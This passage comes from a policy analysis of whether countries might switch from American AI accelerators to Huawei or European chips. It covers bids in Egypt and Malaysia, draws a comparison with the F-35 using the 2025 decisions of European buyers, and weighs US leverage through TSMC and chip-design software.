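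In Egypt, Huawei proposed supplying 1,408 of its top Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 processors for inference. Together they would provide about as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors and take up about 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The US State Department still tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

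Soon afterwards Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre based on Nvidia technology. This may not be the project Huawei bid for, so Nvidia did not necessarily win that contract. If half of the $1 billion were spent on chips at $40,000 each, Egypt would get 12,500 chips, six times as many as Huawei offered, and each would be much faster than Huawei's.

Malaysia could become the first country whose government openly chooses Chinese accelerators over American ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a project meant to increase its control over national data. Wanting that control is consistent with fearing American access, but according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, one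 person familiar with the government's discussions said the government considered the choice purely commercial. The deliberations also came before Nvidia began requiring foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software.

Malaysia would still be subject to US export rules if it chose Huawei. The US government warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate those rules. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, says Malaysia is considering this model. If Malaysia spent the whole $494 million on chips at an assumed $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2 per cent of Huawei's yearly output.

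Reports of interest in Huawei are poor evidence of future sales, because a government that wants better terms from Washington can gain something just by talking to Huawei. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project that would run on Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks. Fortune (2025) reports that Huawei denied having sold any of the chips in Malaysia, but David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already cited the announcement as a reason to repeal the worldwide limits on American chips.

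Huawei's new cloud service may be a better test, since a customer can try it without buying a data centre. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service opened to foreign customers on 30 November, two months after its Chinese launch. However, a customer who left Nvidia for this service would be replacing possible American control with Chinese control, because Huawei could always cut off their access.

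Huawei's chip supply will limit any large move to its products. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Huawei could win a few government projects for which political independence matters more than speed.

### The F-35 comparison

What European buyers said and did in 2025 gives only limited support to CSIS's comparison between AI chips and the F-35 fighter jet.

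| Country | Main concern | Decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | American limits on use, maintenance and parts | No F-35 order |
| Spain | Spending defence money in Europe | Ruled out the F-35 in favour of European aircraft |
| Switzerland | Rising price | Kept the F-35 but planned to buy fewer |
| Denmark | Dependence on the United States | Decided to buy 16 more F-35s |

Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, came closest to voicing the fear that CSIS describes when he said in March 2025 that a less predictable United States might restrict how its allies used and maintained their aircraft. But Portugal had no F-35 order to cancel. Spain did choose European aircraft, but it helps to build the Eurofighter and had ordered 25 more in December 2024, before the change of president in Washington. Switzerland's dispute was about money, and its government cut the planned number of jets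 to stay within the 6 billion francs that voters had approved.

Denmark, which CSIS doesn't mention, is a harder test of the argument. President Trump had refused to rule out taking Greenland by force, and the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted choosing the F-35. Denmark still decided to buy more. It already had the aircraft, trained pilots and maintenance crews, and changing supplier would have been expensive. An AI company with years of software written for Nvidia chips is in a similar position.

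The Pentagon denied in March 2025 that the F-35 has a kill switch, but foreign air forces depend on the United States for software updates, mission data and spare parts. Withholding these would gradually make the jets less useful, rather like refusing to renew a chip's operating licence. Buyers of fighter jets also have more choice than buyers of AI chips, since Spain could buy a good European aircraft instead, while no European company sells an accelerator that can replace Nvidia's best.

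### European and Israeli chipmakers

The same lack of alternatives makes it unlikely that European and Israeli companies would gain much business soon, as CSIS predicts. France's VSORA and the Netherlands' Axelera AI design chips for running AI models, and Israel's Hailo makes small processors for devices such as cameras. They could win customers with modest needs and strong concerns about foreign control. For training large models, the realistic choice is usually between American companies and Huawei, as it was in the reported contests in Egypt and Malaysia.

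Israel is also less independent than the prediction implies. Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli designer of data-centre accelerators, in 2019, and Nvidia has a large Israeli engineering operation. The Netherlands could benefit even if no Dutch accelerator sold well, because any other country that built a leading-edge factory to become self-sufficient would need to buy ASML's machines.

Most chip designers outside China also rely on TSMC for manufacturing and on American software for design. The leading suppliers of that software are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens, whose chip-design software business is based largely in the United States. In May 2025 Washington told the three companies that they needed licences to sell to China, then lifted the restriction in July. In 2020 it used its export rules to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Washington could use the same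 powers against a European designer, although it would have much less reason to.

A European accelerator made by TSMC would therefore protect its buyers from only some American pressure. If it contained no American on-chip control, the US government could not remotely disable the chips already running, so *d* in the flow-and-stock model would be zero. But the US government could still stop the next batch by cutting off the designer's software or access to TSMC, so *q* would remain. Protection against remote disabling might satisfy a hospital or ministry that mainly feared a sudden shut-off. A government that wanted a secure supply of new chips would also need its own factories, and even Rapidus, which Japan is funding for that purpose, is building its most advanced process on American technology.
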